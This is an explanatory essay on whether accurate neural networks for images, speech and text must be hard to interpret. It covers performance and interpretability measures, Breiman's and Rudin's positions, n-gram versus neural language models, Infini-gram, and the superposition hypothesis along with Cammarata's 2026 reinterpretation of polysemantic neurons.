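# Accuracy and interpretability in neural networks for images, speech and text

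## What the tradeoff claims and how both sides are measured

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that a training procedure has fitted to examples, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. The most accurate systems for classifying images, transcribing speech and generating text are all neural networks, and nobody can easily follow how one of them gets from an input to its output. People can follow some simpler models, such as a short list of if-then rules, but those models make more mistakes on images, speech and text. The accuracy–interpretability tradeoff is the claim that, past some point, a more accurate model has to be harder to follow. Researchers have argued about this claim for at least twenty-five years, and much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things on different kinds of data.

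An opaque model, or black box, is one whose outputs people can observe but whose internal steps they cannot readily follow. A model is interpretable by design if a person can read some specified part of its computation directly, without a second model to explain it.

### Inside a network

The usual teaching example is a network that reads handwritten digits. MNIST, the standard data set for this, holds 70,000 small grey images of the digits 0 to 9. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 brightness values, so the input is 784 numbers. The network's units, or neurons, sit in layers. A unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

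a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. The next layer does the same with these activations. The last layer has ten units, one per digit, and the program converts their values into probabilities. Even a small version with one middle layer of 100 units has 79,510 weights and constants (78,500 for the middle layer and 1,010 for the last). Networks in practical use have millions or billions.

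Training sets these numbers automatically. It starts from random weights, runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, a number for how bad the outputs were. A common loss for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer. This loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The program uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to lower the loss, moves them all slightly, and repeats the process with the next batch. Only the loss guides these changes, and it has no term that favours units representing something people have a word for.

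Raj (2025), in *Clarifying Model Transparency*, uses the digit reader to distinguish understanding a network from explaining one of its answers, two tasks that people often confuse. A person designed the network's layout, but working out how the learned weights in all the layers combine to produce the answer "7" is very hard. Explaining one answer is easier because a separate program can colour the pixels that raised the score for 7, typically the horizontal bar and the diagonal stroke. A user learns something about that image from the colouring, but the network as a whole remains just as hard to understand.

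### What counts as performance

For images, the usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the network gives the correct class its highest score. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring classes. Researchers adopted top-5 accuracy for ImageNet, a photograph collection whose standard test has 1,000 classes, because a photograph may show several things but have only one label. A network's top-5 accuracy is never lower than its top-1 accuracy, so comparing one network's top-5 score with another's top-1 score is misleading.

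Speech researchers use word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the lights off in here" and the transcript reads "turn the light off here now", the system has substituted "light" for "lights", deleted "in" and inserted "now". Three errors over six spoken words give a rate of 50 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the system inserts enough words.

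Text models are usually measured by pretraining loss or benchmark scores. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln p over a language model's predictions, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over twenty tokens, including the correct one, would have a loss of about 3.0 nats (e³ ≈ 20). An improvement of 0.1 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 10 per cent more probability on a typical prediction. A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that the model gets right. Users care more about benchmarks, but small experimental models may do no better than guessing on them and still differ clearly in loss, so loss is more useful for measuring small models.

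All of these percentages need care, because a one-point gain removes a larger share of the errors when accuracy is already high. Going from 90 to 91 per cent accuracy removes one error in ten, while going from 98 to 99 removes half of them.

### What counts as interpretable

Researchers have agreed formulas for measuring performance, but not for interpretability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed the machine-learning literature and found that researchers used "interpretable" for several different properties, often without defining it.

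The strictest test of interpretability is simulatability, which requires that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. No family of models passes this test automatically. A linear model (a weighted sum of its inputs) with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to work through than a compact neural network. Trees also show that "reasonable time" is ambiguous. A person can settle any one case in a balanced tree with 1,024 endpoints by answering only ten yes-or-no questions, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind.

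Lipton's decomposability is a weaker requirement, under which each input, parameter and calculation should have its own meaning. For example, a branch of a decision tree might represent "diastolic blood pressure over 150". This requires readable inputs, and its value is easy to overrate. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency. Linear models also often need heavily engineered inputs to approach a network's accuracy, and their weights are then hard to interpret because the inputs themselves are unreadable.

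A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model that a separate method produces afterwards. This approach is attractive because it leaves the model unchanged, so no accuracy is lost. The explanation may not be faithful, however, meaning that it may not describe what the model actually computes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice in which a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a second model that does use race could reproduce most of the predictions. Its "explanation", that the person will be arrested because they are black, would match the outputs but be false about the computation. A high rate of agreement between explanation and model therefore does not establish faithfulness. Rudin also argues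 that explanations must be wrong, since a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. That seems too strong, because an account can leave things out without getting anything wrong, but the burden of proof does belong with whoever offers the explanation.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, found that interpretability still had no agreed definition nearly a decade after Lipton wrote, and proposed one. They call a model interpretable to a particular user if that user, given the same inputs in human terms, reaches the same outputs. Interpretability is then a matter of degree and depends on the user. Checking it directly is infeasible even for small inputs. An image of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, and checking them all at a billion per second would take forty trillion years. (Barbiero and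 colleagues write that this number exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but it is smaller by some fifty orders of magnitude.) They propose verifying only the step from a few named concepts to the answer. Ten yes-or-no concepts give 1,024 cases, which a person could check. The step from pixels to concepts remains unverified and may be just as opaque as before.

Experimenters fall back on things they can count, and the number of parts is the commonest: rules in a list, endpoints of a tree, weights that are not zero. Rudin writes the idea as a formula, in which the training procedure looks for the model f that minimises

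(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (size of f)

When λ is 0.01, an extra rule must raise training accuracy by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. The corresponding count for a neural network is circuit size. Researchers ablate units, which means removing them or fixing them at their average value, to see how few units and connections can still carry out one behaviour. The units and connections that remain are the circuit for that behaviour.

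Other researchers measure the share of a model's output that passes through named concepts. If a bird classifier first computes concepts such as "yellow throat" and "hooked beak" and predicts the species only from them, the share is 100 per cent. The share is lower if the classifier also uses unnamed numbers. It does not measure whether the "yellow throat" number corresponds to yellow throats in the images.

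The proxy closest to the ordinary meaning of interpretability is a human prediction task, in which people study a model and then predict what it will do with new inputs. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an account of a US military research programme, Gunning and Aha say that an automatic measure would be convenient, but only experiments with human users can establish whether explanations work. Such experiments are slow, and their results depend on who takes part.

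### From Breiman to the DARPA chart

The best-known early statement of the tradeoff is in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), by the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman. He contrasted statisticians who assume a simple model of how their data arose with researchers who only want a function that predicts well. Breiman sided with the second group but thought that in prediction, accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict". He called this the Occam dilemma.

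Breiman's evidence was about decision trees. In the late 1970s he grew one to explain delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed it to the assembled judges. One branch split off District N, where cases took longer, and he heard one judge tell another that he had always known they were dragging their feet there. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which grow perhaps a hundred trees with some randomness in each and let them vote, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He compared a single tree with a forest on ten data sets. In detecting diabetes from medical records with eight measurements per person, the tree was wrong 25.3 per cent of the time and the forest 24.2 per cent. On 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten ZIP-code digits, the error rates were 17.1 per cent for the tree, 6.2 per cent for the forest and 5.1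 per cent for a neural network that its builders had tailored to those digits.

Breiman advised getting the accuracy first and then finding out where it came from. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, his random forest had an error of 12.3 per cent, against 17.4 per cent for logistic regression, the standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. He then scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much the forest's error rose. This identified two variables, either of which gave nearly all the predictive power on its own. The regression coefficients had pointed to two others.

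Fifteen years later, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, was recruiting teams for its explainable-AI programme. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals, describes an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, and says that the best performers, such as deep learning (networks with many layers), are often the least explainable. The next day the programme's manager presented the dilemma to applicants as a chart, which has circulated ever since. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, plotted families of methods by prediction accuracy and explainability, with neural networks at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end.

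### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who builds interpretable models, reprinted the chart in 2018 to criticize it. The chart isn't based on data, and its axes have no units. Anyone who tried to run the experiment behind it would have to choose which algorithms to compare. If they compared a tree-growing algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, the result would mostly reflect the difference in age. Rudin (2025) makes the same criticism of Breiman in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. His trees came from CART, the 1984 algorithm, which picks splits by rule of thumb and never searches for the best whole tree. Current methods find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes.

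Rudin reports that in practice, simple models often do about as well as deep networks on tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of late payments, once the data is properly prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Because the researchers could read the models, they found errors in the data, and correcting these improved accuracy more than any choice of algorithm did. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest asked for a black box plus an explanation, but Rudin's group entered an interpretable model, which did just as well and won a prize.

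The better-known case of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict re-arrest, is weaker evidence. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences matches its accuracy on data from Broward County, Florida. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin acknowledges that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison is a good argument against secrecy, but it provides little evidence about how much accuracy a neural network gains from its complexity.

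Gunning's slide is labelled "notional" and headed "Learning Techniques (today)", and the programme aimed to find methods that would improve on the pattern it shows. DARPA wrote that the tradeoff "often" exists, while Rudin denies that it "necessarily" exists, so both can be right.

### Why tables do not settle it for pixels, sound and text

The result for tables depends on columns having fixed meanings. "Number of prior offences" means the same thing in every row, so a rule that uses it is readable. The 112th pixel of a photograph may be sky in one picture and fur in the next. A speech recording is typically 16,000 or so air-pressure values per second, none of which means anything alone. Words do have meanings, but the effect of "not" or "bank" depends on the words around it, and a short list of weighted words leaves out that context. Rudin, the leading critic of the tradeoff, concedes the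 point for images, writing that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense". She proposes a neural network with a readable final stage instead, so her comparison on images is still between one network and another.

The other difference is noise. Rudin's 2025 paper separates problems in which the inputs only partly determine the answer from problems in which they determine it fully. The police may rearrest one of two people with identical records and not the other, so every method soon reaches the same limit on accuracy. Many quite different models then perform about equally well, and together they are called a Rashomon set. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so near-perfect accuracy is possible and a more powerful method has room to do better. Rudin accepts that enormously complex networks dominate vision and language for this reason.

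Breiman's figures fit this reading better than a simple division into tables and pixels. One of his data sets is a table that describes letters of the alphabet by sixteen numbers each. Chance plays little part in which letter a row represents, and the forest cut the single tree's error from 12.4 per cent to 3.4 per cent. Some of that gap may be due to weaknesses in CART. The argument applies better to transcription and image labelling than to text, where many different words can follow a given sentence and next-token prediction is therefore noisy in Rudin's sense.

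### A frontier with four models

Suppose four teams build image classifiers for the same test set, and volunteers then study each classifier and try to predict its outputs. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Outputs people predict correctly | Number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary large network | 90% | 55% | 25,000,000 |
| B, network with named concepts | 86% | 80% | 2,000 |
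| C, pruned network with unnamed parts | 84% | 70% | 40 |
| D, list of rules | 75% | 95% | 60 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. When interpretability is measured by human prediction, B dominates C. Switching from C to B improves both accuracy and predictability, so there is no tradeoff between those two models. None of A, B and D dominates another, and together they make up the capability-interpretability frontier, the set of models for which neither measure can improve without the other getting worse. Moving from A to B loses 4 points of accuracy and gains 25 points of predictability, while moving from B to D loses 11 points of accuracy and gains only 15 points of predictability.

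The claim that a tradeoff exists is about the frontier, so a pair like B and C does not refute it. Most of Rudin's examples are such pairs. They show that particular opaque models were dominated, which is a good reason to stop using those models. A pair like A and D does not prove that the tradeoff is unavoidable either, because experiments can only map the frontier of the models that people have built so far. If a fifth team built a model with 90 per cent accuracy and 85 per cent predictability, A and B would both drop off the frontier.

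The map also depends on the proxy. If the proxy is instead the number of parts, with fewer being better, C dominates D because it is more accurate and has 40 parts to D's 60. C then joins the frontier and D leaves it, even though the volunteers still find D the easiest of the four to predict.

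## Why learned features beat readable ones on pixels and words

One part of the tradeoff follows from logic alone, whatever models people have built so far. Let H be the set of all models that a training procedure could choose, and let R be the readable ones among them. Every model in R is also in H, so

lowest training error in H ≤ lowest training error in R

The best readable model can match the best model overall but cannot beat it. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) start from this inequality to avoid disputes over what "readable" means, since it holds for any definition that lets someone sort models into readable and unreadable ones.

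### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality gives no size for the gap, which may be zero. As *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) puts the condition, a tradeoff arises only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. That set is the Rashomon set, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it exactly. A model f belongs to it if

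training loss of f ≤ lowest training loss + θ

where θ is a small margin that the researcher picks. The larger the share of all models that pass this test, the better the chance that a readable one is among them. In one of their examples there are 100,000 models, of which 1 per cent are good. If the readable models were a random sample of the 100,000, then 526 of them would be enough to guarantee, with 99 per cent probability, a readable model almost as good as the best. If only 0.1 per cent were good, it would take 5,156. Readable models are not a random sample of anything, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge, so the figures illustrate the reasoning and don't estimate any real case. They also offer a practical sign. If many different algorithms score about the same on a data set without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a readable model is worth the trouble.

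The inequality also concerns training error, while users care about error on new cases. Dziugaite and colleagues split the error on new cases into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. Estimation error is how much worse the trained model is than that best model, because it was trained on a limited sample. Restricting the set can raise approximation error but not lower it. It often lowers estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer models that fit the sample by luck.

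Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best possible network has an error rate of 4 per cent and the best possible rule list 7 per cent. With 500 examples, training might pick a network 8 points worse than the best one and a list only 1 point worse than the best list, so the list would have the lower error rate, 8 per cent against 12. With a million examples, both shortfalls nearly vanish and the network has the lower rate, about 4 per cent against 7. Such shortfalls, called estimation error, generally shrink as data grows, and the standard upper limit on them halves when the data quadruples. Photographs and text are available in enormous quantities, so on them the advantage of choosing from a small set of models mostly disappears, while any approximation error remains.

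A readable model can also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues take a rule of the form "A or B or C", in which each part is a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. No efficient algorithm can learn such rules in that form unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, and most theorists believe they are different. But every such rule is equivalent to a long list of three-way alternatives that must all hold, and an efficient algorithm can learn a list of that kind. With 100 input variables, the list draws on 8 million possible alternatives. The resulting model is accurate and can be learned in reasonable time, but it lacks the short form that a person could have read.

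### Variables that somebody has to build

No single pixel has a fixed meaning, so an image classifier needs intermediate variables, such as "edge", "fur" or "ear", that hardly change when the camera moves slightly. Either people define these variables or a training procedure finds them.

Until 2012, people defined the features. The Oxford team in that year's ImageNet contest described a typical system. It computed SIFT descriptors, which record the directions in which brightness changes in a small patch, together with colour statistics. It summarised all the patches of an image in two lists of about 135,000 numbers each, called Fisher vectors, and trained one weighted sum per class on both lists together.

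AlexNet, which a Toronto team of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered under the name SuperVision, started from raw pixel values, with no hand-written definitions of features such as edges or ears. It had five convolutional layers, in which each unit takes input from a small patch and the same weights apply at every position, followed by three layers in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below. The network had 650,000 units and 60 million weights, and the team trained it for about a week on two graphics processors.

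In ImageNet's published results, AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3 per cent with extra training images and 16.4 per cent with only the supplied ones. The best hand-designed entry, from the University of Tokyo's ISI team, had 26.2 per cent. The fair comparison is 16.4 against 26.2, so the learned features removed more than a third of the errors. According to ImageNet's later analysis, the network did better than ISI on nearly all categories, so a few easy classes do not explain the gap. By Semenova and colleagues' sign, this was an unpromising place to look for a readable model, because the three best hand-designed teams were within one point of each other and the network was almost ten points ahead of the best of them.

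In 2012 people lost the written definition of each feature, but they had never been able to follow the classifier's decisions. The Oxford classifier had about 270 million weights for its 1,000 classes, several times as many as one AlexNet, and nobody could have worked through its sums by hand.

Hand-designed methods also still had room to improve. In 2013 Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, three of the Oxford entrants, stacked Fisher vectors in several layers and, with less computation, got results competitive with deep convolutional networks. They closed much of the gap by copying the networks' layered design, which did not make their method easier to read.

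### Predicting words by counting

Text gives a cleaner comparison, because the older method really was readable. An n-gram model predicts a word from the n − 1 words before it by counting. Suppose "sat on the" occurs 200 times in the training text, and "mat" comes next in 90 of those places. Then

P(mat | sat on the) = 90 / 200 = 0.45

Anyone can check both counts with a text search and read the 90 sentences. If 40 of them are copies of one nursery rhyme, deleting the copies changes the probability to 50/160, or 0.31. Every prediction has a complete list of causes, and a person can work out in advance how a correction will change it.

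Counting fails on text that has not occurred before. If "rug" never follows "sat on the" in the training data, its probability there is zero, and so is the probability of any document containing that phrase. Smoothing fixes this by taking a little from every count. If "sat on the" occurs 200 times, followed by 20 different words, subtracting 0.75 from each word's count frees 15 of the 200, or 7.5 per cent of the probability. The model shares this out according to the shorter context "on the". If "rug" has a 2 per cent chance there, it gets 0.075 × 0.02 = 0.0015. The best-known version, Kneser–Ney smoothing, also considers how many different words a word has followed, so "Francisco", which appears often but mostly after "San", gets little of the shared probability. A person could still do the arithmetic with a calculator. Goodman found Kneser–Ney the best smoothing method in every situation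 he examined in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001).

*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) compared count-based language models with other kinds on 0.8 billion words of English. It measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss in nats. A model with a perplexity of 50 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. A count-based Kneser–Ney model with five-word windows scored 67.6. A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a list of numbers forward as its memory, scored 51.3 with some help from n-gram features. A blend of all the models scored best, at 43.8, with 61 per cent of the weight on the largest recurrent network and 6 per cent on the Kneser–Ney model.

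*Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reports a perplexity of 30.0 for a single large recurrent network, compared with 67.6 for the Kneser–Ney model. That is a gain of 0.81 nats, or about 2.3 times as much probability on the right word in a typical prediction. A larger parameter count does not explain the gain, since the network had about a billion parameters and the Kneser–Ney model had 1.76 billion. People can read the counting model despite its size because each prediction depends on only a handful of its parameters.

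Later experiments on the same benchmark show where the gain came from. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) tests counting with longer windows, and *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) tests a recurrent network given only a fixed number of words.

| Model | Words in window, including the one to predict | Perplexity |
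|---|---|---|
| Kneser–Ney counts | 5 | 67.6 |
| Kneser–Ney counts | 8 | 62.9 |
| Recurrent network | 5 | 70 |
| Recurrent network | 9 | 54 |
| Recurrent network | 13 | 49 |

With a five-word window, the network was slightly worse than counting word sequences. It did better only with a longer window, because counting gains little from long contexts. The benchmark's vocabulary of 793,471 words allows about 3 × 10²⁹ five-word sequences, and the training text can contain at most 0.8 billion of them. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but many are ordinary English that doesn't happen to appear in the training text.

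*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) had already proposed solving this problem with a network that learns a list of numbers for each word, with similar lists for words that have similar uses. A training sentence about a cat asleep in the kitchen then also raises the probability of a sentence about a dog asleep in the hall. As in vision, learned variables replace given ones, and the drawback is the same, since no single sentence in the training text accounts for the prediction any more.

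### Counting at the scale of modern data

The counting models of 2013 had far less text than today's language models, so the comparison may have been unfair to them. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) gave a counting model far more text by indexing 5 trillion tokens. Their model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs anywhere in the data, rather than using a fixed window, and counts what came next. A table of all the counts would be too large to store, so the program keeps a sorted list of every position in the text, which lets it find and count any phrase in about 20 milliseconds. It can also fetch the documents behind each count.

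Liu and colleagues tested the model on human-written text, using an index of 360 billion tokens from which they had removed documents that overlapped with the test. It predicted 47 per cent of next tokens correctly, compared with 29 per cent for a five-token model built on the same data. When the longest match ran to 15 tokens or more, accuracy was above 75 per cent. The model is good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", stock phrases and names, but poor at predicting the first token of a name, where the writer is stating a fact and the preceding words rarely match anything exactly.

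Because it still assigns zero probability to some tokens, Liu and colleagues measured perplexity only after mixing its probabilities with those of neural models. The mixture cut the test perplexity of Llama-2 70B, a large open model from Meta, from 4.65 to 3.95, and the smaller Llama-2 13B with counting (4.42) beat the 70B model without it. The counts therefore contained information that the networks had not learned. In open-ended writing, however, the counting part sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, and the text then went off topic. Liu and colleagues concluded that the mixture was not ready to replace neural models.

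*Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that searches the preceding text for passages like the current one and predicts what followed them. Accepting approximate matches as well as exact ones improved next-token accuracy by up to 25 percentage points over other interpretable models. This narrowed the gap to black-box models but did not close it. The model uses a neural network to measure similarity, so a user can see which passage a prediction came from but not fully why that passage was selected.

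Induction heads are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came after it. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit of this kind can carry out a soft version of n-gram smoothing, in which near matches also contribute to the prediction. Plain counting is the special case in which only exact matches contribute. The subset argument applies almost literally here, since the readable predictor is one setting of a more flexible one.

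### Logic or neglect

In late 2026 the strongest text models, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are large neural networks that write working software and mathematical proofs. None of them is interpretable by design. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how such networks learn but not what they learn, and that understanding of their internal mechanisms has lagged behind their capabilities. They expect the gap to widen as models grow unless interpretability research catches up.

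Many researchers take this record as a sign that the tradeoff is general. Dziugaite and colleagues found this view throughout the literature, including in a 2015 healthcare paper where Caruana and colleagues wrote that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility". The view is plausible for pixels and words because useful variables probably outnumber the ones people have names for, so limiting a model to variables people can name discards information.

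The opposing view is that readable methods lost because few people worked on them. Semenova and colleagues remark that practitioners often try very complex models first, when they could try them last. Where researchers have compared both kinds on tabular data, the readable models are often only slightly less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which the best transparent method trailed random forests by less than 5 per cent in accuracy on average. There was also little pressure to improve readable methods, because users can check a photo label or a translation without inspecting the model. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers have little need for interpretable methods where independent methods can check the results.

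Infini-gram gives the neglect view good but limited support. Researchers had mostly stopped at five-word windows because the tables got too big, and better engineering added 18 points of accuracy on the same data. But Liu and colleagues had as much text as the builders of neural models, and their model still failed where it found no close match. Stacked Fisher vectors and approximate matching got further by borrowing from neural networks. Neglect therefore seems to explain part of the gap on images and text, and the need for learned variables the rest. The interpretable-by-design methods that Barez and colleagues survey keep learned variables. They start from a neural network and constrain it, for example by forcing most of its weights to zero during training.

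## What makes a trained network hard to read

Learned variables can be readable. If every neuron responded to one thing that people have a name for, a person could label the neurons and read a network's activations much like the columns of a table. Many neurons in image classifiers do look like this, but others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Most researchers came to explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had found the original evidence for superposition argued that researchers in the field, himself included, had misread that evidence.

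### A neuron for cats and cars

Much of that evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014 and trained on ImageNet. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied its neurons by collecting the photographs that activated each one most strongly and by using feature visualisation. Feature visualisation starts from random pixels and changes them step by step to raise one neuron's activation. The calculation is the same as in training, except that it adjusts the image instead of the weights.

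Neuron 55 in a late layer called 4e responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether it was detecting something the two have in common and decided it was not, because the synthetic images showed eyes and whiskers in some cases and shiny car fronts in others.

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars makes a network's decisions harder to follow. A high activation could mean either one, so the weights leading out of the neuron have no clear meaning on their own. Later layers can distinguish the two only by using other neurons, so anyone tracing the decision has to track those as well. Removing the neuron to correct a mistake about cats may also change how the network classifies cars.

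*Zoom In* also described a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a neuron for cars combines signals from neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons to save space, and they called this superposition.

### More features than dimensions

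Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show when such sharing pays. Its input is a list of n features. Each is usually 0, meaning absent, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

The weights W give each feature i a direction Wᵢ in the space of hidden numbers. To store a feature, the network multiplies the feature's value by its direction and adds the result to h. To read the feature back, it takes the dot product of h with the same direction, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. It then adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. Training minimises the average of

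Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance that the experimenters gave to feature i.

Suppose that only feature i is present, with a value of 1, and that the constants are zero. The reading for any other feature j ought to be 0, but before the cut-off at zero it is Wᵢ·Wⱼ, the dot product of the two directions. This false reading is called interference. In a version of the network without the cut-off or the constants, the loss is roughly proportional to

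Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from failing to store features, and the second is the loss from interference. Two directions have a dot product of zero only if they are perpendicular, and a plane can hold only two perpendicular directions. With two hidden numbers, this version of the network therefore does best by storing the two most important features and dropping the rest.

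The cut-off makes sharing cheaper, because a negative false reading becomes zero and costs nothing. Take four equally important features and two hidden numbers, with these directions:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) |
| Car | (−1, 0) |
| Violin | (0, 1) |
| Lamp | (0, −1) |

If only a cat is present, h is (1, 0). The readings for cat, car, violin and lamp are 1, −1, 0 and 0, and the cut-off turns them into 1, 0, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. If a cat and a car are both present, their directions cancel, so h is (0, 0). The output shows neither, and the squared error is 2.

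Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often the features in a pair cancel. Suppose each feature is present (with a value of 1) with probability p, independently of the others. Each of the two pairs cancels with probability p², and each cancellation adds 2 to the loss, so the average loss is 4p². The alternative is to give cat and violin a hidden number each and always guess p for the other two features, which has an average loss of 2p(1 − p).

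| Probability that a feature is present | Loss with four features sharing | Loss with two features stored |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.0004 | 0.0198 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below one third. A fifth feature also fits if the directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. A cat alone then causes a false reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and negative readings for the other two features. Adding a negative constant can cancel the 0.31, and lengthening the directions slightly brings the cat's own reading back to 1. Errors again occur only when features coincide, which can now happen in more ways.

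Training alone can lead a network to store more features than it has hidden numbers. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance using two hidden numbers. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

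Someone who looked at only one hidden number in the pentagon network would see it change in response to four or five unrelated features. The grouping would also be arbitrary. In the four-feature case, pairing the cat with the lamp works as well as pairing it with the car. If large networks also share neurons among unrelated features, a person can learn little about what a neuron is for from the things that activate it, and has to separate the features before interpreting the network. Sparse autoencoders are second networks meant to do this by rewriting a model's activations as a few active features out of many.

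Superposition could let a network represent far more features than it has dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the toy model shows only that training can produce superposition when features are sparse. The experimenters chose that model's features, whereas nobody knows in advance which features a photograph contains, so researchers had to infer superposition from neurons that seemed to respond to a mixture of features.

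### Cammarata's second reading

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that those neurons were never arbitrary mixtures, but calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks.

The Chinese journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains why the interpretation of neuron 4e:55 changed. Feature visualisation alters an image in whatever way raises the neuron's activation fastest, and because ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appear in the synthetic images whether or not the neuron depends on them. Cammarata's team restricted the method to patterns of activation that real photographs produce, and also looked at what lowers the neuron's activation most. By this account the neuron detects V shapes. A fox's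 pointed face, a jet of flame, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat all raise its activation, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it.

Describing the neuron by shape is better than describing it as "cats and cars", because it lets us predict the neuron's response to objects nobody had considered. A flat-fronted van, for example, should activate the neuron less than a car with a pointed bonnet. How coherent the neuron seems also depends heavily on the vocabulary used to describe it. It looked incoherent to people sorting photographs by object name until they sorted them by shape instead.

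Cammarata also reinterprets the car circuit. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and are left-right symmetric, and the team checked this by tracing and ablating the connections. Dogs dominated the old synthetic images because the training data has far more dogs than cars. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination of "dog" neurons in which the car signal was supposedly hidden. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure the theory requires, so the only direct evidence for this kind of hiding in a real image network is one contested example.

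Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features, which other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn, and kept its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons are now easily interpretable. If the original network had mixed unrelated things in its neurons because it had too few of them, the retrained network should have done so too. Size alone therefore can't explain why the original was hard to interpret.

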